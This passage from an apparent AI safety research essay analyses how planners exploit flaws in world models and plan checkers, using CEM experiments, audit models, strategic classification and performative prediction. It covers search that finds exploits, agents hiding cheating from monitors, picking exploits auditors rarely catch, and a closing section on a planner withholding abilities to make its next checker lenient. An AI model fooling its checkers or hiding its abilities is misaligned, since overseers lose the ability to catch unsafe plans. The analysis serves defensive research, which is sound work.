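The experiments use three publicly released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Each takes an image of a scene and a sequence of actions, and predicts the compressed features that a vision network would extract from an image of the resulting scene. The planner receives a picture of the goal, and a plan's predicted cost is the distance between its predicted outcome and that goal. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. A plan has 25 actions, and the model predicts one new state for each block of five.

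The main search method is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each iteration, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and fits the next sampling distribution to them. After 30 iterations, it returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan. The other method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also samples repeatedly, but it averages the samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost.

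Tian and colleagues ran each planner once per problem and executed its current plan after every iteration. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved a peak of 56% of the 148 problems after 11 iterations, then 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The search found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some iteration, but by iteration 30 it had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed. In all 61 Wall problems that allowed a comparison, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

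CEM cannot distinguish a good candidate from one whose cost the model underestimates, because both have low predicted costs. At iteration 10 on Wall, an average of 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44 per cent did, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on the model's errors. In their survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same tendency to favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. They point out that incomplete data or a partly hidden scene can cause such errors without an attacker.

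On Wall, the cause was a flaw in the training data. In the images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent's position. CEM's search found oversized actions that exploited this flaw, without being given any information about it. The model's validation loss had looked normal, so its average error did not reveal the flaw (see "Guarantees that cover every plan"). When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

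They ran the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Those seven include all three world models and both search methods. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, and in two of those on none, so a long search seems to end in an exploit only if the model has errors that the search can reach.

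The failing plans were hard to tell from working ones. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for separating the two and rated each on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect separation. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. No score based on the model's prediction or the planned actions did better than 0.63. The prediction-based scores did poorly because the search had already selected for predictions that looked like success.

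Clipping every action to the range in the training data helped on some tasks. On Wall it cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 37 per cent and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube the share stayed at 16 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the actions had been out of range. The plans in Cube's lost problems combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, and no limit on individual actions can rule out such sequences. Clipping also lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom.

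### A check that reads the actions back

Tian and colleagues' own remedy is to check whether a plan's actions agree with the states the model predicts. They train a small network to infer the agent's action from two consecutive states. Their "round-trip check" applies this network to a candidate plan's predicted states and compares the inferred actions with the planned ones.

The network infers only the sum of the five actions in each block, because two states do not determine the individual actions. An agent that moves right and then up ends up in the same place as one that moves up and then right. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the sum did so almost perfectly, while one trained to recover the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

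If r is the average squared mismatch, the planner now minimises

predicted cost + λr

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A working plan beats a failing one that the model rates better when

λ(r of the failing plan − r of the working plan) > predicted cost of the working plan − predicted cost of the failing plan

The check therefore doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably. It only has to penalise them by more than the model's error favours them.

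With the check, success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, while planning time rose by at most 3.1 per cent. Stopping CEM at its best iteration instead gives 0.56 on Wall. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, the check raised success from 0.56 to 0.94. But the check can reduce success when a planner had lost few of its solved problems. On a block-pushing task with JEPA-WM, where CEM had lost only 6 per cent of them, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

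The mismatch is part of the objective that the planner minimises, so the planner searches against the check as well as the model. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, rose slightly on Cube and barely changed on TwoRoom. One would expect the fall on Wall if the longer search had begun to find plans that satisfied both the world model and the network but still failed. Success stayed well above the 0.28 that CEM reached alone, so the check made exploitation harder but did not end it. Nobody designed these planners to defeat the check, and one built to do so might succeed sooner.

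### Search effort as a manipulation cost

CEM's plans on Wall were much worse at iteration 30 than at their best, 19 iterations (5,700 candidates) earlier. That extra search is a small manipulation cost, and the planner did it in normal operation, without any hostile aim.

The figure depends on the planner's access to the model. CEM gets a numerical score for every candidate and uses the scores to direct its search. A planner that learns only whether each candidate is accepted or rejected has less information, and its search might take far longer. The figure also depends on the planner's capability. CEM has no information about the world beyond the model's predictions, while a more capable planner could reason about where the model is likely to be wrong.

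These are also small simulated tasks in which failure means missing a goal. A catastrophic plan that passes a safety specification could be much rarer than a plan that stops on the wrong side of a wall, so the percentages do not carry over. Tian and colleagues also observed that the agent could recover by planning again. With searches of only 10 iterations on Wall, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems and its second brought the total to 88%. This recovery does not carry over either, because an agent can only try again if the first plan has done no lasting damage.

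### Evaluation coverage as an agent gains tools

Planners with more tools may have more flaws to find. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent whose work has many aspects, of which its evaluators check only some. Each tool adds at least one aspect (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that interact (whether the output of one is a suitable input to the other). With T tools, and a fraction α of the pairs interacting, the number of aspects is at least

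N(T) = T + αT(T − 1)/2

If checking one aspect costs at least c and the evaluation budget is C(T), evaluators can cover at most C(T)/c aspects. The covered share is therefore at most

2C(T) / (αcT(T − 1))

which tends to zero as T grows unless the budget grows at least as fast as T². Suppose a fifth of all pairs interact and the developers can afford two checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 aspects, and they can check them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090 aspects and 200 checks, which cover 18 per cent. With 1,000 tools the coverage is 2 per cent.

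Wang and Huang prove that an agent with limited effort puts too little of it into the aspects that are not checked. In plan checking, the interactions that the world model leaves out go unchecked, so a planner can make a plan worse in those respects without lowering its score.

One objection is that a single overall judgement could cover every interaction. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. Their own model weakens this reply, because an agent rewarded with a single score equal to the developers' true objective would allocate its effort correctly. Similarly, a planner can't exploit a checker's one-bit verdict if it is always right. Whether a planner can exploit the judgement therefore depends on how many interactions the world model predicts correctly, and a good general theory of how tools behave could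 predict many of them without a separate check for each. Wang and Huang also accept that their result does not apply where evaluation covers every aspect, which they consider technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI.

Their prediction that the same model will do worse on unchecked aspects when it has more tools still needs a direct test. The nearest evidence comes from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often language-model agents with tools exploit flaws in their tasks. Exploits were more common in harder tasks with longer chains of steps, and some models that never exploited flaws in the standard tasks did so in harder versions. But simple changes to secure the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, without reducing success at the tasks. At least with current agents, gaps in evaluation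 may therefore multiply while a few of them account for most of the exploitation.

### Whether a capable planner would avoid fooling its evaluator

Wang and Huang's agent gives weight λ to its evaluation and the rest to what the developers actually want. If λ were zero, gaps in the evaluation would not distort its work. Some alignment researchers argue that a capable planner could have a λ much closer to zero than CEM's.

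Suppose an AI system's goal is to make diamonds, and it uses an internal evaluator to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce. If it searches all possible plans for the highest estimate, it will probably find one that the evaluator greatly overestimates and that produces few diamonds. But a capable system can predict that searching this way would leave it with fewer diamonds, and so search more carefully. It might consider only a handful of sensible plans, avoid the kinds of plan on which its evaluator is unreliable, or distrust an estimate that looks too good, as people do when they turn down an investment because the promised return is implausibly high. On this view, only a system that has high evaluations as a goal in themselves has a reason to look for its evaluator's mistakes.

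The argument is a good reason not to treat CEM as a model of every future planner. But it assumes that the planner wants a real outcome and can tell when a search method is likely to mislead it. Even people who sincerely want the truth talk themselves into cults and bad ideologies, and a planner that searches much more widely than a person would have more chances to mislead itself.

A further assumption, that the evaluator belongs to the planner, matters more for plan checking. The planner loses diamonds if its own evaluator is wrong, but the checker belongs to the developers. If the planner wants diamonds and the checker protects people, the planner succeeds with a plan that makes many diamonds and harms people in a way the checker misses. It would therefore gain from fooling the checker, even while it took care not to fool itself. The objection removes the incentive to exploit the checker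 only if the planner also cares about whatever the safety specification is meant to protect.

Developers can partly test what a planner optimises for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes its grader rewards. The test trains a model on synthetic documents teaching it that the grader rewards one behaviour and its users want another, then observes which one it follows. Teaching it only what the grader rewards would leave the result ambiguous, since a model might follow the grader because it believes its users want the same thing.

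### Making exploitation costly with audits

If neither the effort of searching nor the planner's own aims supply a manipulation cost, developers might impose one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the classical game. A lender publishes a linear rule and announces the probability p of detecting a fake for each feature that applicants can fake. The stakes Δ are the difference in payoff between being accepted and being caught, so they include the lost loan as well as any penalty.

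In their example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, rejection 0, and being caught −1, which makes the stakes 2. A rejected applicant can get accepted by raising her income, earning a credential, or faking either her income or her reported assets. Auditing adds pΔ to the cost of a fake:

| Route to acceptance | Cost without audits | Cost with 5% detection | Cost with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
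| Fake the assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fake the income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise the income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

She fakes her assets when the chance of detection is 5 per cent and earns the credential when it is 40 per cent, although the rule and the costs of all the changes are the same in both cases.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti define the rent D of a fake as what the applicant saves by faking instead of taking the honest route. When no honest route is worth taking, D is the whole surplus from faking. They prove that, with linear costs, audits deter the fake exactly when

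pΔ ≥ D

Faking assets saves 0.4, so the lender needs to detect at least 20 per cent of such fakes. Faking income saves 0.3, so it needs to detect at least 15 per cent of those. The lender has to meet both conditions, because an applicant whose assets alone were audited would fake her income instead. When agents have many overlapping ways to cheat and the lender can carry out only a fixed amount of inspection, choosing what to inspect is NP-hard.

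When faking costs nothing, the classical rules can no longer distinguish agents, but audits can still deter fakes. If both fakes were free, each would save 0.6, and detecting 30 per cent of fakes would be enough to deter them. A lender that audits can therefore keep using an informative feature that it would otherwise have to ignore.

The inequality has the same form as the condition for the round-trip check to work, which was that the extra penalty on a failing plan had to exceed the planner's apparent gain from it. But CEM applied that penalty to every candidate during its search. An audit usually comes after the search, so it deters only a planner that anticipates it or has learned from earlier audits.

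### Penalties that an AI planner would mind

A loan applicant wants to avoid losing money or going to prison. Developers could penalise a planner by giving it less reward in training, retraining it, or shutting it down. Retraining or shutdown deters a planner only if it has aims that these would set back and it takes this into account. A lower reward, however, changes the planner's behaviour during training whether or not the planner wants reward.

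In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of penalty. They trained small language models on a flawed reward, audited a random share of the answers with a more reliable reward, and fined answers that the flawed reward had overrated by more than a set tolerance. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent improved the models' win rate in quality comparisons by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe audits did barely better than none. This differs from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's condition, which depends only on the product of detection and stakes and so suggests that rare, severe audits should work as well as frequent, mild ones. Part of the advantage of frequent audits may come from the experiment's design, because audited answers also received the reliable reward in place of the flawed one, so more frequent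 audits gave the model better training as well as more regular fines.

Penalties can also train an agent to hide its cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a mathematical model of an agent that loses its reward when a monitor catches it cheating. The penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent expects it can solve. On tasks it cannot solve honestly, hidden cheating still benefits the agent unless hiding is difficult or the monitor catches nearly all of it. Hochberg finds two alternatives that avoid this under suitable conditions: removing the reward for cheating whether or not anyone detects it, and rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that a task has no solution. A developer could apply the second by rewarding a planner for reporting that it has found no safe plan.

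There is little direct evidence on whether current agents respond to the prospect of getting caught. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, found that telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less. This gives no sign that the agents avoid cheating when they think someone may be watching, but it does not show that penalties would fail, because suspecting a test is different from knowing about a penalty.

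### How large the gain is, and when detection comes

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti limit the stakes because the law limits penalties and people can lose only so much. Developers' penalties are limited too, since developers can take away only things that the planner values and that they control. The planner's gain from an exploit may have no comparable limit.

Suppose an unsafe plan that the checker would accept is worth G to the planner, its best safe plan is worth S, and getting caught costs it L compared with having its plan rejected. If auditors catch the unsafe plan before anyone carries it out, the planner also loses G, and the expected value of trying is (1 − p)G − pL. It will prefer the safe plan when

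p ≥ (G − S)/(G + L)

If they catch it only after the planner has obtained what it wanted, the expected value is G − pL, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (G − S)/L

With S and L both equal to 1, these are the detection rates needed:

| Value of the unsafe plan (G) | Detection before the plan runs | Detection after the planner has its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | Impossible |
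| 100 | 98% | Impossible |

Late audits stop working once the extra gain exceeds the penalty. Early audits can always work in principle, but the detection rate has to approach 100 per cent as the gain grows. Raising S helps in both cases, which is another argument for rewarding the planner when it honestly reports failure. If G is 2 and S is 1.5 instead of 1, early audits need to catch only 17 per cent of attempts.

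Raising the penalty is less useful if auditors make mistakes. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, auditing beyond the level that deters gaming only harms honest applicants, and eventually they stop applying. Similarly, if auditors often penalise safe plans, S falls and the planner has less reason to prefer them.

The hardest premise to satisfy is that p is known. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assign each kind of fake a fixed detection rate, but a planner can look for the exploit that auditors are least likely to notice. If auditors would catch one exploit 90 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, the planner will use the second and face only a 1 per cent chance of being caught. The models that Wang, Du and colleagues trained may have begun to do this. When audits targeted answers above a known threshold of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it.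 Random audits are harder to anticipate, and they worked as well per audit as targeted ones, but random selection does not help when auditors examine an exploit and miss it.

Developers therefore need a lower bound on the detection rate for every exploit the planner could find, which is about as hard to get as a lower bound on the manipulation cost. Getting such a bound is more realistic when the planner misdescribes its plan. Before anything leaves the building, a laboratory can sequence a sample of the DNA it has made and compare it with what the checker approved. Neither that comparison nor rerunning the world model will detect a danger that the model missed, so auditors would need evidence from another source, such as a contained experiment that reveals the harm before release.

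## What a population of different agents contributes

If a few loan applicants find a way of faking that a lender's auditors always miss, the lender makes a few bad loans and the rest of its business goes on as before. Strategic classification relies on this tolerance for error throughout, because its guarantees describe populations in which no single agent matters much. Variety in the population averages out a rule's mistakes, and it can make the response to a change in the rule gradual. But agents who differ in their ability to game a rule are also harder to judge. With a single planner instead of a varied population, developers can lose both benefits of variety, though they may also avoid this drawback.

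### Averages, and a planner that chooses among candidates

In Hardt and colleagues' game, a flaw in the classifier reduces accuracy in proportion to the share of the population that can use it. If only one household in a million can reach the flaw, accuracy falls by one millionth. The other households start too far away to reach it, and they cannot choose where they start.

A planner can choose. For a single task it may generate a great many candidate plans and submit whichever it likes best among those that pass. Let q be the chance that a candidate is unsafe and the checker would accept it anyway. Among n independent candidates, the chance that at least one such plan exists is

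1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million, this comes to about 63 per cent when the planner generates a million candidates and 95 per cent when it generates three million.

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for a learned rule. Reducing the margin ε in Hardt and colleagues' guarantee to that level would require about 10¹⁶ labelled examples under their sample-size condition. Even then, the guarantee would apply to a plan drawn at random, and a search of ordinary size could still find an exception.

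The planner may not submit such a plan even if one exists. Suppose all the other candidates are safe plans that pass. A planner that ranks its candidates by something unrelated to the checker's errors submits an unsafe plan with probability q, however many candidates it generates. A planner that always prefers an unsafe plan submits one whenever one exists, which is 63 per cent of the time in the example.

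Most planners would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the planner picks the candidate it values most, and call that candidate's value v. Let r be how many times likelier an unsafe accepted plan is to have the value v than a safe plan is. The chance that the chosen plan is unsafe is then

rq / (rq + 1 − q)

If q is one in a million, the chance is one in a million when r is 1, one in a thousand when r is 1,000, and one half when r is a million.

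The number of candidates affects this result only through v, because a longer search finds plans that the planner values more. More search is therefore dangerous when r rises with v, which tends to happen if the safety specification forbids something useful. If a planner is told to raise a company's profits, for example, honest savings can achieve only so much, and nearly all plans above a certain profit may involve fraud. If safe plans serve the planner's aims as well as unsafe ones, r stays near 1 and a long search does little harm. Developers who cannot be sure of this could limit how strongly the planner selects (see "Guarantees that limit how strongly the planner selects").

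In Tian and colleagues' experiments, r rose for a different reason, since the planner's own ranking came from the flawed world model.

The figure of 63 per cent also assumes that the candidates are independent. If the million candidates were a thousand groups of near-identical plans, with every plan in a group sharing the same flaw, the chance of finding an unsafe plan that passes would be 0.1 per cent. A directed search such as the cross-entropy method can instead raise the chance, because once an error in the model puts one plan at the top of the ranking, many later candidates will share the error.

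### When repeated retraining settles down

When a bank finds that applicants are adapting to its rule, it usually fits a new rule to the new data, and the applicants adapt again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) work out when this process ends. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it was meant to predict, and they treat strategic classification as a special case. Developers face the same question when they refit a checker to plans made in response to the previous version.

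Let θ stand for the parameters of a rule, such as the weights it gives to different features, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once the rule is in use. The rule is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data returns the same rule. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each rule is scored on the data it produces, which makes it the counterpart of the strategic maximum. A stable rule need not be optimal, because agents might respond to some other rule in a way that gives the designer a lower loss.

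Their main theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data move by an average of at most εd.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere.

Retraining converges to a unique stable rule if

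ε < γ/β

If the current rule changes by a distance d, the data move by at most εd, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd. The slope also changes by at least γ for each unit the rule moves, so the best rule moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is one half, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable rule, and ten rounds cut it about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

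A simulation of credit scoring tests the theorem with applicants who want the lowest possible predicted risk of default. Each applicant shifts her features by an amount proportional to the bank's weights, so a small change in the weights changes her features only slightly. But if applicants care only about being accepted, a small change in the cutoff can make them give up altogether.

### What one best responder does to the sensitivity condition

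The scoring example from "What known and bounded manipulation costs contribute" shows how a spread of drafts keeps ε finite. Suppose developers raise the threshold from t to t + h. Drafts that are still worth raising go h further. Others have become too expensive to raise, and these fall back from the old threshold to where they started, 2/k lower. With drafts spread evenly between 0 and 2, at most a fraction h/2 of them fall back. The submitted scores therefore move by an average of at most about

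h + (h/2)(2/k) = h(1 + 1/k)

So ε is at most 1 + 1/k, or 2 when the manipulation cost is 1.

Now suppose there is only one draft. As the threshold rises, the planner raises its submission to match until the cost of doing so reaches 2, and then the submission drops back by 2/k all at once. When k = 1, an arbitrarily small change in the threshold can move the submission by 2 points. No finite ε can bound this response, so no loss function can satisfy the condition.

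The smoothing in the first calculation comes from the spread of the drafts. One planner working on many different tasks could provide this smoothing as well as a population of different agents could, provided each draft changes separately in response to the checker. This condition fails if the same exploit works for many tasks, because a small change to the checker may then let the exploit through, and the planner can switch all those tasks to it at the same time.

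### Exact and noisy responses

Even a large population of agents does not guarantee stability when the loss counts errors, because an error count changes in steps and has no curvature. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies this case. Exact best responders move just far enough to pass or not at all, so their submissions pile up on the threshold and leave an empty gap below it. Variation in costs does not fill the gap, since an agent's cost determines whether it moves but not where it goes. Allowing agents to respond only approximately does not fill it either, because such agents may overshoot the threshold but never stop short of it.

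Real populations often look nothing like this. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that American credit scores from 2003 show no visible jump at 620, a cutoff many lenders used at the time. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it classified them as having high incomes. Participants who could see how the app weighted their behaviour mostly changed it in the direction the app rewarded, but by widely varying amounts.

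The exception they cite is New York's high school exit exams. The distribution of scores used to jump at the pass marks because the teachers who graded the exams knew the marks and nudged students over them. The jumps disappeared after the grading reforms of 2012. Students had the same reason to aim for a pass mark but could not control their scores so precisely. A capable planner that can test its plans against a copy of the checker is in roughly the same position as the teachers.

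Exact best responses make retraining unstable when some agents do not respond at all. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a threshold on a single score that rises with the chance of being qualified. A stable threshold exists if every agent best responds, but not if some randomly chosen fraction of agents, however small, never changes its features. Retraining then swings between the threshold that would be best without gaming and a higher one.

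The gap explains why the high threshold cannot last. Strategic agents have left the range just below it, so the data there come only from agents who never move, and many of those are qualified. The designer sees that good applicants are being turned away and lowers the threshold. Strategic agents, including unqualified ones, then move to the new threshold, and the designer has to raise it again. A plan checker could face the same mixture if a planner had optimised some plans against it and other plans were written without the checker in mind. Refitting the checker to all of them would then periodically loosen it and let through bad plans that had been optimised against it.

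Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which agents aim slightly wrong. Each agent responds to the parameters θ plus its own random error, which has standard deviation σ. Some then overshoot the threshold and some fall short, and the overall response becomes smooth. When the parameters change by a distance d, the probability of any event in the resulting data changes by at most

d/(2σ)

This smoothness guarantees at least a locally stable rule, meaning one that small adjustments do not improve. Under mild conditions, the guarantee still holds when the population also includes agents who never move. It weakens as agents become more precise. For a threshold change of 0.01, the bound is 1 percentage point if σ is 0.5 and 10 points if σ is 0.05. If σ is 0.005, the bound is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

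A capable planner is likely to have a small σ, especially if it can query the checker. But even a large σ provides much less of the benefit when there is only one planner. The crowd's response is smooth because thousands of agents make separate errors, which average out. A planner with one mistaken belief about the threshold applies that belief to all its plans, so its response still jumps, but at a point the developers did not expect. Randomness in how the planner writes its plans does not help much, because a planner that generates many versions and keeps the best can discard the ones that fall short.

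Assuming exact responses at least errs on the strict side. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare this assumption with every model in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the threshold falls. They show that, under mild conditions, assuming exact responses gives the highest optimal threshold, and they object because qualified people then spend the most to be accepted. Developers may care less about what a planner spends, but if it has to distort safe plans to get them accepted, those plans become less useful.

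### Stability without assumptions about the response

Developers can get a form of stability from a planner whose responses jump if they are willing to randomise. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove this using regret, the total loss of a sequence of rules beyond that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Suppose developers publish a rule in each of T rounds, see the response, and update the rule by a deterministic method whose regret stays below R_T whatever the responses are. They then draw one of the T rules at random each time they need one. On the data that this mixture brings about, its expected loss exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

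R_T/T

The proof requires no assumption about how the data depend on the rule. Each round's response is drawn from the distribution that the current rule produces, so the observed losses differ from the expected losses only by random errors that average to zero. The remaining excess loss is the regret. For convex losses, gradient descent keeps the average regret, R_T/T, below 1.5GW/√T, where G bounds the slope of the loss and W is the greatest distance between two permitted rules. If G and W are both 1, the average regret is below 0.015 after 10,000 rounds.

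Farina and Perdomo illustrate the result with an example from Perdomo and colleagues. A rule predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise, much as a single opponent might choose it. No prediction is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the designer retrains on all past outcomes, the predictions approach one half and the mixture of them becomes stable, although each prediction is still wrong by about one half.

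A stable plan checker could be just as unsatisfactory. Suppose a planner knows two exploits, and the developers have time to run only one extra simulation per plan, which can detect only one of them. If they announce which simulation they will run, the planner uses the other exploit, and all T of its plans pass. Running the better of the two simulations every time would have caught at least half of those plans. Regret is therefore at least T/2, and the theorem does not apply to any deterministic choice between the simulations.

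Announcing a probability for each simulation solves this problem, because the expected loss is then linear in the probability and gradient descent has low regret. The probabilities settle near one half, and the planner uses each exploit about equally often. No fixed probability would have done better on the plans the planner submitted, so the checker is stable, but half of the exploits get through.

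If developers don't randomise, there may be no stable rule to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that even when one exists, finding it can be computationally intractable once agents' response is too strong for Perdomo and colleagues' condition. They also cite worst cases in which stable rules have the highest loss of any rule. A developer might not notice, because stability is much easier to confirm than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the data from one rule are enough to check whether that rule is stable, while checking that it is optimal requires knowing how agents would respond to every other rule.

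Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to responses that depend on the whole history of published rules, which matters for long-lived agents (see "A planner that influences how its checker is updated").

### How differences in gaming ability hide what a score means

When a search engine ranks websites, a high score may mean that a site is relevant or that its owner is good at search engine optimisation. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), agents differ in their natural action (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

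The same economists use a simple version of the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). An agent with natural action η and gaming ability γ produces the score

x = η + mβγ

where m is how easy the score is to manipulate and β is the weight that the designer's decision gives to it. (These Greek letters have nothing to do with those in the retraining condition.) The designer wants the decision to match η, and the loss is the square of the gap between them.

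If everyone has the same known gaming ability, mβγ is a constant, so the designer can subtract it and recover η exactly, however strong the gaming is. The score loses information about η only because γ varies between agents. For example, if η and γ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is also 1, then when the designer gives the score full weight, half of the score's variance comes from gaming ability.

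The designer can reduce this loss by committing to give the score less weight, which gives agents less reason to game it. In the same case, a designer who keeps refitting the rule to the latest data ends up with a weight of about 0.68 and a loss of 0.32. The best weight to commit to is about 0.59, with a loss of 0.29. Once agents have responded to that weight, a weight of 0.74 would fit the data better, so the designer has to keep the commitment and not raise the weight.

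Developers who know how well a single planner can game a score can subtract the gaming and judge what is left, but only if that ability is the same across all the planner's plans. A planner may be good at making chemical syntheses look safe and poor at doing the same for financial plans, in which case its own plans muddle the score much as those of a population of different agents would. Tian and colleagues' world model erred by different amounts on different plans, so subtracting its average error from every plan's score would not have changed their order.

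### A crowd with two costs and a planner with one unknown cost

The scoring example can be used to compare a mixed crowd with a planner of unknown type. The drafts are the same as before, half of them safe, and the threshold is still 3. In the crowd, half the agents have a manipulation cost of 0.5 per point and half have a cost of 2. The planner is equally likely to have either cost, and the developers do not know which it has. An agent or planner with the lower cost can get every draft accepted, while one with the higher cost can get none accepted.

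| Who submits the drafts | False acceptances, as a share of all drafts | False rejections, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A large crowd, split evenly between the two costs | 25% | 25% |
| One planner with a cost of 0.5 | 50% | None |
| One planner with a cost of 2 | None | 50% |

The expected rate of false acceptances is 25 per cent in both cases. The crowd's actual rate will be very close to that, while the planner's will be either 50 per cent or zero. Which is worse depends on the harm. An organisation that could survive a quarter of its plans going wrong, but not half, would be safer with the crowd. If a single unsafe plan would be fatal, it would be safer with the planner, because the crowd is almost certain to supply one and the planner leaves an even chance of avoiding it.

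Developers also gain more from learning the planner's cost than from learning the crowd's costs. Once they know the planner's cost, they can set a threshold that gets every verdict right. With the crowd, no single threshold gets the error rate below 25 per cent, even if the developers know exactly how the costs are distributed. A threshold of 2 gives correct verdicts for the higher-cost agents but accepts everything from the lower-cost agents, while a threshold of 5 gives correct verdicts for the lower-cost agents but rejects everything from the higher-cost agents.

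At a threshold of 3, the developers can tell from one verdict how hard it is for the planner to raise its scores. In the easier case, though, that verdict accepts a draft with an even chance of being unsafe. The developers would also have to repeat the test whenever the planner might have found an easier way to raise its scores.

### Why copies of one model do not make a crowd

In the scoring example, running a thousand copies of the planner would not restore the averaging that a crowd of different agents provides. If the copies share one manipulation cost, the checker still wrongly accepts either half of all their drafts or none. Giving the copies different tasks varies their drafts, but they still know how to exploit the same weaknesses in the checker.

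Partial differences between planners help less than one might expect. Suppose n planners have equally variable error rates, and the correlation between any two of them is c. Their average error rate is then as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent planners. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand planners are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

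Current language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. On one set of benchmarks, two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. These rates cannot be used directly in the formula, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. They also concern test questions, not attempts to get past a checker. Still, models that share so many mistakes would probably also overlook many of the same dangers in a plan.

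Buying planners from different companies may not solve the problem. In the larger of the study's two benchmark comparisons, which covers 349 models, being from the same company was associated with an agreement rate about 7 percentage points higher. In the smaller comparison, the difference was about 2 points. Models from different companies therefore still shared many of their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so planners may become less independent as they improve.

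Shared errors also weaken a checker built from the same model as the planner. If the planner has overlooked a danger, the checker may overlook it too, even without any deception. A second checker that misses half of the unsafe plans the first one misses only halves the rate of false acceptances. If each checker independently missed 1 per cent of unsafe plans, adding the second would cut the rate a hundredfold.

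Like a population of different agents, a thousand copies of one planner can cover a thousand times as many plans as a single copy if they sample different candidates. An exploit that any copy finds will work for all the others.

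## A planner that influences how its checker is updated

Once any copy of a planner finds an exploit, the planner's developers will want to change the checker to block it. They would normally watch what the planner submits and publish a better rule. This works only if the submissions show what the planner can do, and a planner that expects the next version of the checker to judge its plans may have a reason to hide its abilities.

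### Why learning methods assume myopic agents

The learner in Shao and colleagues' work depends on agents responding honestly. Whenever it rejects a qualified agent, it drops the more demanding half of its candidate rules, so an agent that could have moved but chose not to would make it discard good rules. If the learner starts with 1,024 candidates and the planner declines to move on ten safe drafts, only one rule remains, and it is easy to satisfy. The planner would lose ten acceptances and then face a lenient checker for as long as that rule stayed in use.

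Shao and colleagues exclude this behaviour by assuming that agents are myopic, meaning that each responds to the current rule as if no other would follow. In their analysis of retraining, Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the data depend only on the current rule.

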